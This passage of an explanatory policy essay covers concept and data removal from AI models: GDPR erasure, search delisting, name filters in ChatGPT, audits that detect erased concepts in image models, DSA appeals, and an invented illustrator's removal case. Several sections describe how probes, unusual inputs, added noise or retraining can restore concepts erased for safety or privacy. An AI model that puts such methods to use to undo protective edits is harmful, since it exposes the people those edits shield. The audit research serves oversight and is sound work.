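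If the fallback becomes law, developers will probably argue that a filter adequate for medical histories must also be adequate for less sensitive data, such as birthdays. Their opponents can answer that the exception covers only sensitive data that end up in a model by accident, and leaves Article 17 unchanged.

Another part of the package, which could matter more, would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. Either way, people would find it harder to get data erased on the ground that training was unlawful, and more of them would have to rely on their right to object. The governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, according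 to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the EDPB's test for models would probably survive.

### Google Spain and twelve years of delisting

Europe has long experience of private companies deciding what people can find under a name. In 1998 a Barcelona newspaper published notices of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's debts. A Google search for his name still led to them more than a decade later. Spain's regulator rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld his complaint against Google.

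In May 2014, in the case known as Google Spain, the EU's highest court held that a search engine must remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. The page stays online, and searches for other words can still find it. The person's privacy generally outweighs both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page, but the balance can change if, for instance, the person plays a role in public life.

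The court left Google to apply this test. Regulators later published 13 criteria to guide the decision, including whether the person is a public figure or a child, whether the information is accurate and up to date, whether it concerns their working life, and whether a journalist published it. Anyone whose request Google refuses can complain to the national regulator or go to court.

Google's researchers reported that from 2014 to 2017 people asked the company to remove about 2.4 million links, and that it removed 43% of those it reviewed. Private individuals made almost nine in ten requests, while politicians and officials asked it to remove about 34,000 links. A thousand frequent users, many of them law firms and reputation managers, made roughly 15% of the requests. By the mid-2020s the total requested had passed five million links, and Google had removed about half.

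Google refused more than half of the early requests, which counters the common fear that private companies would remove too much if they decided such cases. Zittrain, whose name ChatGPT later blocked, has criticised the right to be forgotten for giving companies more reason to remove information than to keep it, according to a comment in the forum thread about David Mayer. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether Google refused the right requests, because they don't see the individual files.

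Publishers have the weakest position in this system because they are not a party to the decision and the ruling gives them no right of appeal. In July 2014 Google restored several links to Guardian articles after the newspaper complained, but the Guardian could complain only because Google had told it about the removals. Sweden's regulator fined Google in 2020, partly because it thought such notices undermined the right of the person who had requested the removal.

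### What carries over to a chatbot

AI companies can easily adopt the procedure for erasure requests. They can accept requests about a named person, apply published criteria, answer within a month and give reasons that a regulator can review. The European Data Protection Board suggests letting people report personal data that a model has reproduced, and the circumstances in which it did so, so that the developer can replicate the problem and consider how to make the model unlearn the data.

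In 2022 the EU's highest court held that Google must remove a link if a person provides sufficient evidence that a significant part of the information it leads to is manifestly inaccurate. The person doesn't need to win a court case against the publisher first, and Google doesn't have to investigate the claim itself. Holmen could have met this standard with a clean criminal record and proof that his sons were alive.

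Delisting is also worth copying because it is narrow. Google removes particular links from searches for one person's name, so Costeja's request did not hide results about other people named Costeja. A chatbot that searches the web could do almost the same by ignoring a specific page when someone asks about a specific person.

Information in a model's weights is much harder to target this precisely. A link leads to a fixed page that a reviewer can read, whereas a model may produce the same false story in different words each time, or only in Norwegian. A filter has to recognise the claim as well as the name, and distinguish between people who share the name. OpenAI's 2024 filter did neither, but a language model that checked each answer before the user saw it might do both.

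A chatbot's answer also has no publisher who might notice a removal and object, as the Guardian did. The decision harms readers and namesakes, but Article 17 gives them no right to information about somebody else or to have their own name mentioned. OpenAI restored "David Mayer" within days, after newspapers in several countries had written about the block. A namesake whose blocked name attracts no attention can only ask the company to restore it.

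## Finding out what has been removed

When OpenAI's filter blocked the name "David Mayer", ChatGPT at least displayed an error message. A model with an erased concept draws something else, and the company usually has no duty to disclose the change. Black Forest Labs, for instance, explains why it edited its released image models but describes what it suppressed only as "certain concepts". The European Open Source AI Index found no published training code for FLUX.2 [dev], so outsiders can't check the code to find out what was removed.

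Someone who asks for a picture of a little-known massacre and gets a quiet street may conclude that the massacre never happened, or that the model is bad at history. Users also suspect deliberate removal where there may be none. When Stable Diffusion 2 responded poorly to Greg Rutkowski's name, some users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists. Emad Mostaque denied this and said the new component for processing prompts was trained on data with fewer artists and celebrities, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) notes that he was less keen to discuss whether fear of lawsuits had influenced the change.

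In 2024, users complained that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew badly deformed people. Some blamed the filtering of sexual content, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. Stability later cited poses and words that were rare in the training data (The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3, promises much improved model*). Both explanations could be true, because a filter against nudity may also discard many pictures of people lying down.

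### Reading the edit from the weights

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TRACER, which can identify the concepts erased from an open-weight model without generating any pictures. It requires the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words. The user doesn't need to know which erasure method the developer used or how many concepts are missing.

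TRACER subtracts the original weights from the edited ones. If one again pictures words as arrows, the difference shows which arrows the model now treats differently. TRACER combines these differences into a grid of numbers, G, called the footprint. If x is a candidate word's arrow, scaled to length 1, the share of the footprint that the word explains is:

share = xᵀGx / tr(G)

Here tr(G) is the total size of the footprint. TRACER can also give less weight to the directions that most words share, so that a word doesn't score highly just for resembling all the others.

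Suppose a developer has erased churches and violins, and that "church" explains 60% of the footprint and "violin" 40%. If the arrow for "chapel" has a cosine of 0.9 with the arrow for "church" and 0 with the arrow for "violin", "chapel" explains 0.9² × 60%, or about 49%. Ranking words by how much each explains on its own would put "chapel" ahead of "violin". TRACER picks "church" first and then calculates how much each remaining word would add. "Chapel" adds nothing, because "church" already explains its share, while "violin" adds the missing 40%.

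To estimate how many concepts the developer erased, TRACER measures after each pick how far the best remaining word stands out from the rest:

confidence = (top score − median score) / (upper quartile − median score)

As long as TRACER has an erased concept left to find, one word usually stands out. Once it has picked all the erased concepts, the confidence drops sharply. In the example, the drop would come after the second pick.

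Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with twelve erasure methods, on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 with two methods each, and on two video generators. They erased between one and 20 objects or artistic styles at a time. A result counted as correct only if TRACER named every erased concept and no others. On the image models, TRACER scored 100% in nearly all settings, and its lowest score was 92%, for ten styles removed with Erased Stable Diffusion. On the video models, its lowest score was 90%.

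Comparing pictures from the two versions worked much less well. When the researchers used Erased Stable Diffusion to remove five objects, ranking objects by how much worse the model now drew them found only 16% of those removed, even though the researchers had supplied the number to look for. Collateral loss probably explains much of this, since a related object damaged by the removal can look like a target.

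TRACER has several limits:

- **It needs the version from before the edit.** Outsiders can't use it on a closed model, or on an open-weight model whose developer made the edits before the first release.
- **It detects only edits to the weights.** It would miss a filter, or a gap in the training data like the one in Adobe's Firefly.
- **The concept has to be on the list.** The main object tests used 1,000 names. An extension can build phrases of up to three words, but it sometimes returns only part of the right phrase.
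- **It has not been tested on faces.** Deng and colleagues left them out because the erasure methods they tried also damaged unrelated pictures, which would have made the results hard to interpret.

The tests also used models that had changed only through erasure. If a developer improved how a model draws hands in the same update, the footprint would include that change too, and TRACER would probably be less accurate. The reported scores may depend on the batch of models. When a method called SPEED had erased five objects, TRACER found the right number of erased objects in 92% of models in one test but the exact set in every model in another.

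### Has the concept gone?

An auditor who knows what a developer erased still has to find out how thoroughly it was erased. Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides the model, steering it away from the concept, but the model may still be able to draw it. In destruction, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the edit makes pictures of it so unlikely that the model draws something similar instead.

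Besides searching for unusual inputs and giving the edited model an unfinished picture to complete, the researchers used two other kinds of probe to tell avoidance from destruction. One adds random noise during generation so that the model can produce pictures it would normally miss. The other tracks what the model draws in place of the erased concept as the erasure gets stronger. The substitutes tend to vary under avoidance, while under destruction the model tends to settle on one.

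The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and three styles. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely.

| Method | Name typed | Unusual input | Picture begun by the original model | Added noise | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (cross-attention only) | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
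| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

UCE and Erased Stable Diffusion appear to work by avoidance. An auditor who only searched for unusual inputs that bring a concept back would classify STEREO as destruction, but STEREO resisted less well when it had to finish a picture. Gradient ascent resisted best on average, but in some cases adding noise brought a concept back after the searches for unusual inputs had failed.

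A successful probe shows that the model can still produce the concept under the conditions tested, but a failed probe doesn't show that it can't, because another probe might succeed. A success is weaker evidence if the auditor supplied part of the answer. For example, a half-finished picture of a church already contains the building's outline, so a model that completes it may have kept less information about churches than the result suggests.

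In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded how the original model responded internally to a concept, then added a fixed signal based on that response to the edited model as it generated pictures. Bicycles reappeared in 81% to 100% of pictures, depending on the erasure method. Georges Seurat's style reappeared in 55% to 94%, Van Gogh's in at most 15% and Monet's in none. Some of the pictures contained only textures or parts of the target. Shi and colleagues point out that the signal carries information about the concept, so their test shows that the edited model still responds to such a signal, but doesn't show that the model had stored everything needed to draw a bicycle.

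Many erasure methods change only the layers that connect the text to the picture, which helps explain why concepts survive. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weights these methods usually edit make up about 2% of the image network, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*. Their method also edits layers that handle visual patterns, and it scores much better on tests that bypass the prompt. But its training uses signals from this kind of test, so an independent auditor would learn more from a probe that the developer hadn't trained against.

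### Prompts, weights and records

An auditor who can only enter prompts can still find out how a model behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor needs at least this access, because it provides evidence about the actual system. For example, the auditor could show that one generator never draws a particular protest although its competitors do. But the pictures alone wouldn't reveal the cause, as with Firefly's portraits of famous people.

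The auditor also has to suspect that something is missing. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which someone has trained a model to add things that the prompt doesn't mention. Software can look for words that describe the unexpected content in the pictures, but a removed concept leaves nothing in them to describe.

Language models are easier to audit this way because they often refuse in words. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues used automated queries, with slightly more control over the model than an ordinary user has, to find about five in six of the 36 topics that one model's developers had trained it to refuse. They also examined a version of DeepSeek's R1 from which the company Perplexity had tried to remove Chinese censorship. It had passed Perplexity's fixed set of test questions, which, like any fixed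 test, could find only the refusals its designers thought of, but a compressed copy still refused some politically sensitive topics.

With access to the weights, an auditor can use the internal probes and, if the original version is available, TRACER. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that prompts alone aren't enough. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) reaches a similar view about image models on sharing sites such as Civitai, where the uploader's description may be incomplete or misleading. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared the weights of open language models before and after fine-tuning and found previously undocumented training priorities, including Chinese ideological content.

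A company could also give an auditor less than the full weights. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared only the scores that two versions of a language model gave to possible next words. The comparison pointed to more than a third of the biases that researchers had deliberately planted. This method is a useful start for an auditor with no other leads, but poor grounds for certifying that a model has no hidden changes.

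The company's records can show who asked for a removal, why the company agreed, which pictures it left out of the training data and whether it tested for other losses. An investigator can't learn most of this by prompting the model or examining its weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides such information into structural, procedural, operational and technical material. Governance documents are fairly safe to share, but an auditor who sees only policies can judge what the company intended, not whether it succeeded. Sharing technical material such as weights allows stronger conclusions but carries the greatest security risk.

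An auditor with both records and weights can check one against the other. If a company's list contains 12 erased styles and TRACER finds 13, the auditor can ask about the extra one. A company with a closed model could allow this check on its own computers without publishing anything.

### The cost of a public list

Disclosing which concepts have been removed would let users recognize when a removal explains a strange picture and look elsewhere for what they want. It would also make political removals harder to hide. Lu and colleagues warn that people could misuse erasure to suppress culturally or politically significant concepts.

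The most serious harm from disclosure is to private people. Suppose a woman asks a developer to erase her face after strangers have made nude pictures of her. A harasser could learn from a public list that she had objected, and if the weights were open, he could train her face back in. Deng and colleagues raise this concern about TRACER. The original model may be able to draw thousands of people, but no one can tell from it which of them asked for protection.

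Since they didn't test faces, they haven't shown that TRACER could expose her. But a developer that publishes an edited model alongside the original shouldn't rely on secrecy. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed on five datasets that comparing a model's outputs before and after a deletion can reveal whose data the developer deleted. The comparison could work even when the developer deleted several records together, so batching requests isn't complete protection.

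Privacy may therefore be a reason not to erase private individuals one by one from open weights. A company with a closed model can keep a list of blocked faces on its own computers. An open-weight developer could instead suppress a broader ability, such as making realistic nudes from uploaded photographs. This would protect people without singling them out, but it would also block some lawful pictures.

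The risk to private people is a weak reason for hiding everything else. A company can name the historical events, political subjects and broad categories it has erased without exposing anyone who asked for help. It should also name the politicians it has erased, because voters have an interest in knowing whom a model won't depict. Artists could choose whether to be listed. Greg Rutkowski objected publicly and would lose little by being listed, but another painter might fear that a listing would encourage someone to publish an add-on that restores the style.

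For private people, the company could publish only the total number of names and let an auditor check the names in confidence. But if the total rises from 40 to 41 in the week after a widely reported complaint, readers can guess whose name the company added. A rounded annual figure would reveal less.

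## Proposals for deciding openly: requests, reasons, limits and appeals

A public list of removed concepts shows users what a company has decided, but not whether the right people made the decision or how to get it changed.

### Six answers to the question of who should decide

David Holz ran Midjourney on the view that a developer may choose what its product makes, much as a magazine chooses what to print. Somebody has to choose, because selecting training data involves thousands of decisions before any outsider has seen the model. A developer can also fix a bad rule within hours, and users who dislike its choices can go to a competitor. But users can leave over a rule only if they know about it, and someone who asks for a picture of a president and gets a stranger may not realize that a rule is the cause. Companies can address this by publishing their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example,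 describes how the company intends its models to behave, but it doesn't list every name the company's filters block.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Bernice King would give the decision to the affected person or their family. These people bear the harm and often notice it first. But they may also want to stop criticism, and they have no reason to consider a namesake or an artist with a similar style. Exemptions for satire and news, like those in the NO FAKES bill, could protect some criticism, but somebody else would have to decide whether an exemption applies.

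Legislatures and courts have the best claim to legitimacy. They act in public, they bind every company at once, and voters can remove the legislators. The members of the European Parliament who pushed for the ban on nudifiers took this view. Opponents can object that a state may use this power to protect itself, as China does with its list of forbidden subjects, and that legislation is slow, as with the NO FAKES bill, which is in its fourth version after three years. Courts can restrain a legislature that goes too far, as Judge Mendez did in California. The only good reply to the complaint about slowness is that a legislature can set the procedure and leave individual requests to others.

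ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, has proposed "social media councils", independent bodies that would hear complaints about platforms. David Kaye supported the idea in 2018, when he was the United Nations' expert on free expression. Such a council could develop expertise without having to sell a product or win an election. Critics ask who would pay and appoint its members, and why a company would obey it. The law can address funding and appointments by certifying the bodies and making companies pay their fees, but getting companies to obey has proved harder.

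Others want ordinary people to decide. The technologist Aviv Ovadya has argued for "platform democracy", in which a company convenes people chosen by lottery, roughly as a court convenes a jury. Most of a global company's users cannot vote in the country that regulates it, and a lottery also reaches people who would never file a complaint. A lottery can still miss small groups. If 1% of the population belongs to a group, a random panel of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including none of them. Organisers can invite people from small groups, such as midwives or queer artists, to testify, but the panel still decides by majority vote.

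Finally, each user could choose. In a 2023 essay on who should decide how AI behaves, OpenAI proposed letting users customise its systems within limits set by society. This suits subjects such as nude paintings of invented adults, where people disagree and don't need a common answer. It doesn't protect a woman whose colleague wants a nude picture of her, because he controls the setting. Supporters can respond by confining settings to pictures that harm nobody else. Even then, the company has to choose the default, which many users never change.

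These answers conflict less than they seem to, because removing a concept involves several decisions, which different people could make. An illustrator, for example, may be the right person to request a removal but not to decide how far it extends.

### The rights Europeans have against platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives people a procedure for disputes over what they post. The text, as published by the Council of the EU, divides it among four articles:

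- **Article 14** requires a service to explain its restrictions in plain language and to apply them proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression.
- **Article 17** requires a company that hosts users' material to give reasons when it restricts something. It must state the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it.
- **Article 20** gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported something can complain too, and software can't decide the complaint alone.
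- **Article 21** lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision isn't binding.

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so a procedure that covered only legal orders would miss nearly all of them.

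The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. In the year to March 2026, the Centre made about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Users won 88% of these cases, but 7,378 of the wins were by default, because the platform never supplied the material in dispute. When the Centre could look at the material, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time, or 48% for removals under the rules on adult nudity.

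In one of these cases, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes complained to the Centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed a picture in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture for adult users in March 2026.

Winning an appeal to an outside dispute body often doesn't change what the platform does. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. TikTok's eventual treatment of the content matched the body's view in about 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. The law requires both companies to engage in good faith, so the effect of a non-binding decision seems to depend mostly on whether the company is willing to follow it.

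### Does a refusal to generate count?

The rights in Articles 17, 20 and 21 depend on the user having supplied something, as the Czech photographer had supplied a photograph. If an image generator declines to draw a birth, the company has no photograph to take down. A lawyer could argue that the prompt is itself information from the user, or that a refusal suspends part of the service. Neither argument would help much with an erased concept, because the service still accepts the prompt and returns a picture.

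A user who publishes the result, however, is entitled to reasons if the platform removes it, as when X takes down a Grok picture. Model-sharing sites such as Civitai fall in between. An add-on that imitates an illustrator is a file that a user uploaded, so the uploader could probably demand reasons for its removal. The Act may therefore give more protection to somebody who publishes a style as a file than to somebody who types a prompt.

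On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules, making it the first AI chatbot subject to them (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as respond to prompts, in a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

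From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, reduce them, undergo a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the assessment could cover training data. They also see a case for including the chat function, though the designation leaves this unsettled. If they are right, the Commission could ask OpenAI whether its filters hide lawful medical or political subjects. But the appeal rights in Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, not search engines, so the designation doesn't give users a way to appeal when a prompt fails.

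### The Oversight Board and the Santa Clara Principles

Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 and funds it through a separate trust. People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision about a post, and the Board picks a small number of cases. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it can reject them.

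One of the Board's first cases resembled the failures of image generators. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed them for health education. The company restored the post and asked the Board to drop the case, but the Board ruled anyway. It recommended telling users when software had removed their posts and letting them appeal to a person. The case also led Meta to improve how its software recognises such posts. A company could use complaints about an image generator's filter in the same way, but the Board doesn't hear such complaints.

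The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary code that civil society groups and academics wrote in 2018. Under the code, companies should publish the number of removals, notify the people affected and offer an appeal. A 2021 revision added, among other things, that companies should tell users when a government was involved in a removal. That disclosure would be useful for models too, but the code covers posts and accounts.

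### Asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used public input on rules that they apply in training, so these exercises can affect the weights.

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The organisers merged duplicates, left out statements without enough agreement, and trained a language model on the rest. About half of the resulting principles overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias in tests.

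That is good evidence that a company can turn public votes into a working model, but weaker evidence about removing concepts. People voted on broad principles, such as impartiality, and never had to decide whether a rule against sexual images covers a drawing of breastfeeding. Leaving out statements that lacked agreement also excludes the disputes that most need a decision.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic methods. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in many countries to compare possible answers to sensitive prompts, and checked their preferences against its Model Spec. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some of the suggested changes and declining or postponing others.

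| Institution | What it covers | Can it affect what a model produces? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Material that users supply | Rarely, and not an erased concept |
| Risk assessment of ChatGPT under the same Act | The design and functioning of the service | Possibly, from January 2027, but without individual appeals |
| Oversight Board | Posts on Meta's platforms | Only through changes to Meta's general policies |
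| Santa Clara Principles | Posts and accounts | Only if a company chooses to extend them |
| Anthropic's 2023 exercise | Principles used in training | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | Rules used in training | Yes, where OpenAI accepts the advice |

The institutions with a proper appeal mostly deal with posts, and the exercises that reach the weights have no appeal.

### Nine steps for a removal

No law or company policy combines the following steps, but most of them already exist somewhere.

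1. **Standing.** The Digital Services Act lets anybody report illegal material. For a private interest, such as a likeness or a name, the affected person or an authorised representative should have to ask. A platform can stop processing reports from people who often send baseless ones, and a developer would need the same power.
2. **A stated ground.** Under Article 9 of the Act, an authority that orders a removal must cite the law and explain how the material breaks it. A company acting on its own rule can cite the rule.
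3. **A written boundary, with examples on both sides.** The recitals to the EU's nudifier ban do this in part. Bogen and colleagues show why examples are necessary. If a person wants their photographs deleted from a training set, the request may or may not include family pictures, or pictures in which they are a face in the background.
4. **The narrowest effective means.** Article 9 limits the territory of an order to what is strictly necessary. The same test can apply to the choice between a filter and an edit to the weights.
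5. **Tests on the target and its neighbours.** Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CE-SDWV*, which presents an erasure method, distinguish under-erasing the target from over-erasing unrelated concepts. A company should set pass marks for both before it sees the results.
6. **Notice.** The person who asked gets the reasons, and a user whose prompt fails gets a message that identifies the rule.
7. **Appeal.** The person who asked, refused users and people with a neighbouring name or style can all appeal, first to the company and then to an outside body.
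8. **A review date.** *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (2021) expects people to keep reassessing a model's risks and benefits, and argues that owners therefore need ways to edit or retire it after release. A removal that was reasonable for one version may be unnecessary or inadequate for the next.
9. **Outside audit.** Somebody independent repeats the tests and compares the company's records with what its system does.

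### An invented request

The following case is invented, including the people, the company and every number.

Ines Varga is a Hungarian children's book illustrator known for foxes in moonlit towns, drawn in black ink and gold. On 1 March she writes to Pictor, a company with a closed image generator. She wants its model to stop imitating her style, even when users don't type her name.

Pictor confirms Varga's identity through her publisher and accepts that she has standing. Because no law protects a style, it relies on its own published rule that living artists may withdraw their names as style prompts. Varga also sends two generated pictures that look like copies of particular pages, and Pictor passes these to its copyright team.

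Pictor then drafts the boundary. It includes "A fox in the style of Ines Varga", common misspellings of her name, and the titles of her books when people use them to request her style. It excludes "A fox in a moonlit town, black ink and gold", a poster for a talk by Varga, and a portrait of a swimmer who has the same name.

Before testing, the company sets three pass marks. At most 5% of prompts with her name may produce a picture that looks like hers. Recognition of three similar illustrators may fall by at most five percentage points. The system may refuse at most 5% of harmless prompts that mention her name. As in the Erased Stable Diffusion study, judges compare each picture with five of the artist's real works, but here they answer only yes or no. Each figure in the table comes from 300 prompts.

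| Version | Her name typed: result looks like hers | Style described without her name: result looks like hers | Similar illustrators still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70% | 22% | 80% |
| Filter on her name | 2% | 22% | 80% |
| Her name erased from the weights | 6% | 19% | 71% |
| Her style erased from the weights | 3% | 5% | 48% |

Pictor's first filter blocked her name wherever it appeared and refused 62 of 200 harmless prompts (31%), including the poster and the swimmer. The company replaced it with a language model that checks how a prompt uses the name. The new filter, which is the one in the table, refused 6 of 200 (3%).

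Erasing Varga's name from the weights narrowly fails the first test and clearly fails the second. (With 300 prompts, the fall from 22% to 19% could easily be chance, but the fall from 80% to 71% probably isn't.) Erasing her style is the only option that gives her what she asked for, but it also removes two-fifths of the model's ability to imitate the other three illustrators. Two of them don't mind. The third, Tomas Berg, uses Pictor to sketch his own book covers, and he points out that he was drawing black and gold foxes ten years before Varga was.

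On 29 March Pictor grants the request in part. It blocks her name as a style prompt but declines to erase the style. Its written reasons are that she is entitled not to be an option in somebody else's product, that she shares the style with others, and that the filter was the only measure to meet all three marks. Pictor acknowledges in the decision that prompts describing the style still produce something like her work about a fifth of the time, and that the filter doesn't recognise uploaded pages from her books. It will review both points in a year. Users who type her name see a message that cites the rule, suggests describing the picture instead and links to an appeal form. Pictor adds her name to the public list because she agrees to it.

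Varga appeals to an outside panel. The panel rejects her appeal on the style because it finds that Pictor applied its rule fairly and weighed the harm to Berg. But she shows that Hungarians put the surname first, and that the filter let through 41 of 50 prompts for "Varga Ines". The panel tells Pictor to fix this within a week. Later, an auditor writes a fresh set of prompts and gets 4%, which is higher than Pictor's 2% but still below the threshold. The auditor also finds no names on the filter without a recorded decision.

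Varga may reasonably feel that she has lost, since a client can still describe her foxes to the model instead of hiring her. Another company could have given more weight to her income and erased the style. The procedure doesn't settle which decision is right, but it lets Varga see why Pictor refused, lets Berg be heard before he loses anything, and catches a mistake about Hungarian names that nobody at Pictor had noticed.

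### Where the procedure fails

This process is too slow for some harms. Varga waited four weeks for a decision, but a woman whose colleague is making nude pictures of her can't wait that long. In cases like hers, a company should block first and give reasons afterwards, with the block expiring unless somebody confirms it. A temporary block on sexual pictures of a real person does the public very little harm. Letting politicians use the same shortcut would be dangerous, because a candidate could get a block two weeks before a vote and keep it until losing the appeal two months after the vote.

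The tests also take a lot of work. The table covers four versions of the system and three kinds of prompt, or 3,600 pictures. If three people each spend ten seconds judging every picture, one illustrator's request takes 30 hours. A thousand requests would take 30,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 17 full-time employees. Pictor could afford this more easily than a start-up could. It could also avoid most of the work by testing the filter alone and editing the weights only when a filter can't work. Small developers might share a testing service or have an exemption like the one in the Digital Services Act, but an exemption could also cover some of the worst nudifier sites, which are small businesses.

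An audit can't yet prove everything it is supposed to. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits and verifying a model's properties among the unsolved technical problems. For instance, an auditor may have trouble confirming that the system a company presents for testing is the one its customers use. The procedure also doesn't help if a government orders a removal and forbids the company to disclose it.

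These proposals are hardest to apply to open-weight models. If Pictor had published its weights, people could have left out the filter or reversed an edit. If Berg had then won an appeal, Pictor could have restored his style in the next version but not in the copies people had already downloaded.

An open-weight developer therefore has to do most of this work before release. It can collect requests for some months, publish the proposed boundaries, test the edits together and hear objections while it can still change them. After release, it is often more useful to complain to the site that hosts an add-on, which can remove the file and, in the EU, has to tell the uploader why. Nobody can demand the same of a person who keeps a copy on their own computer.
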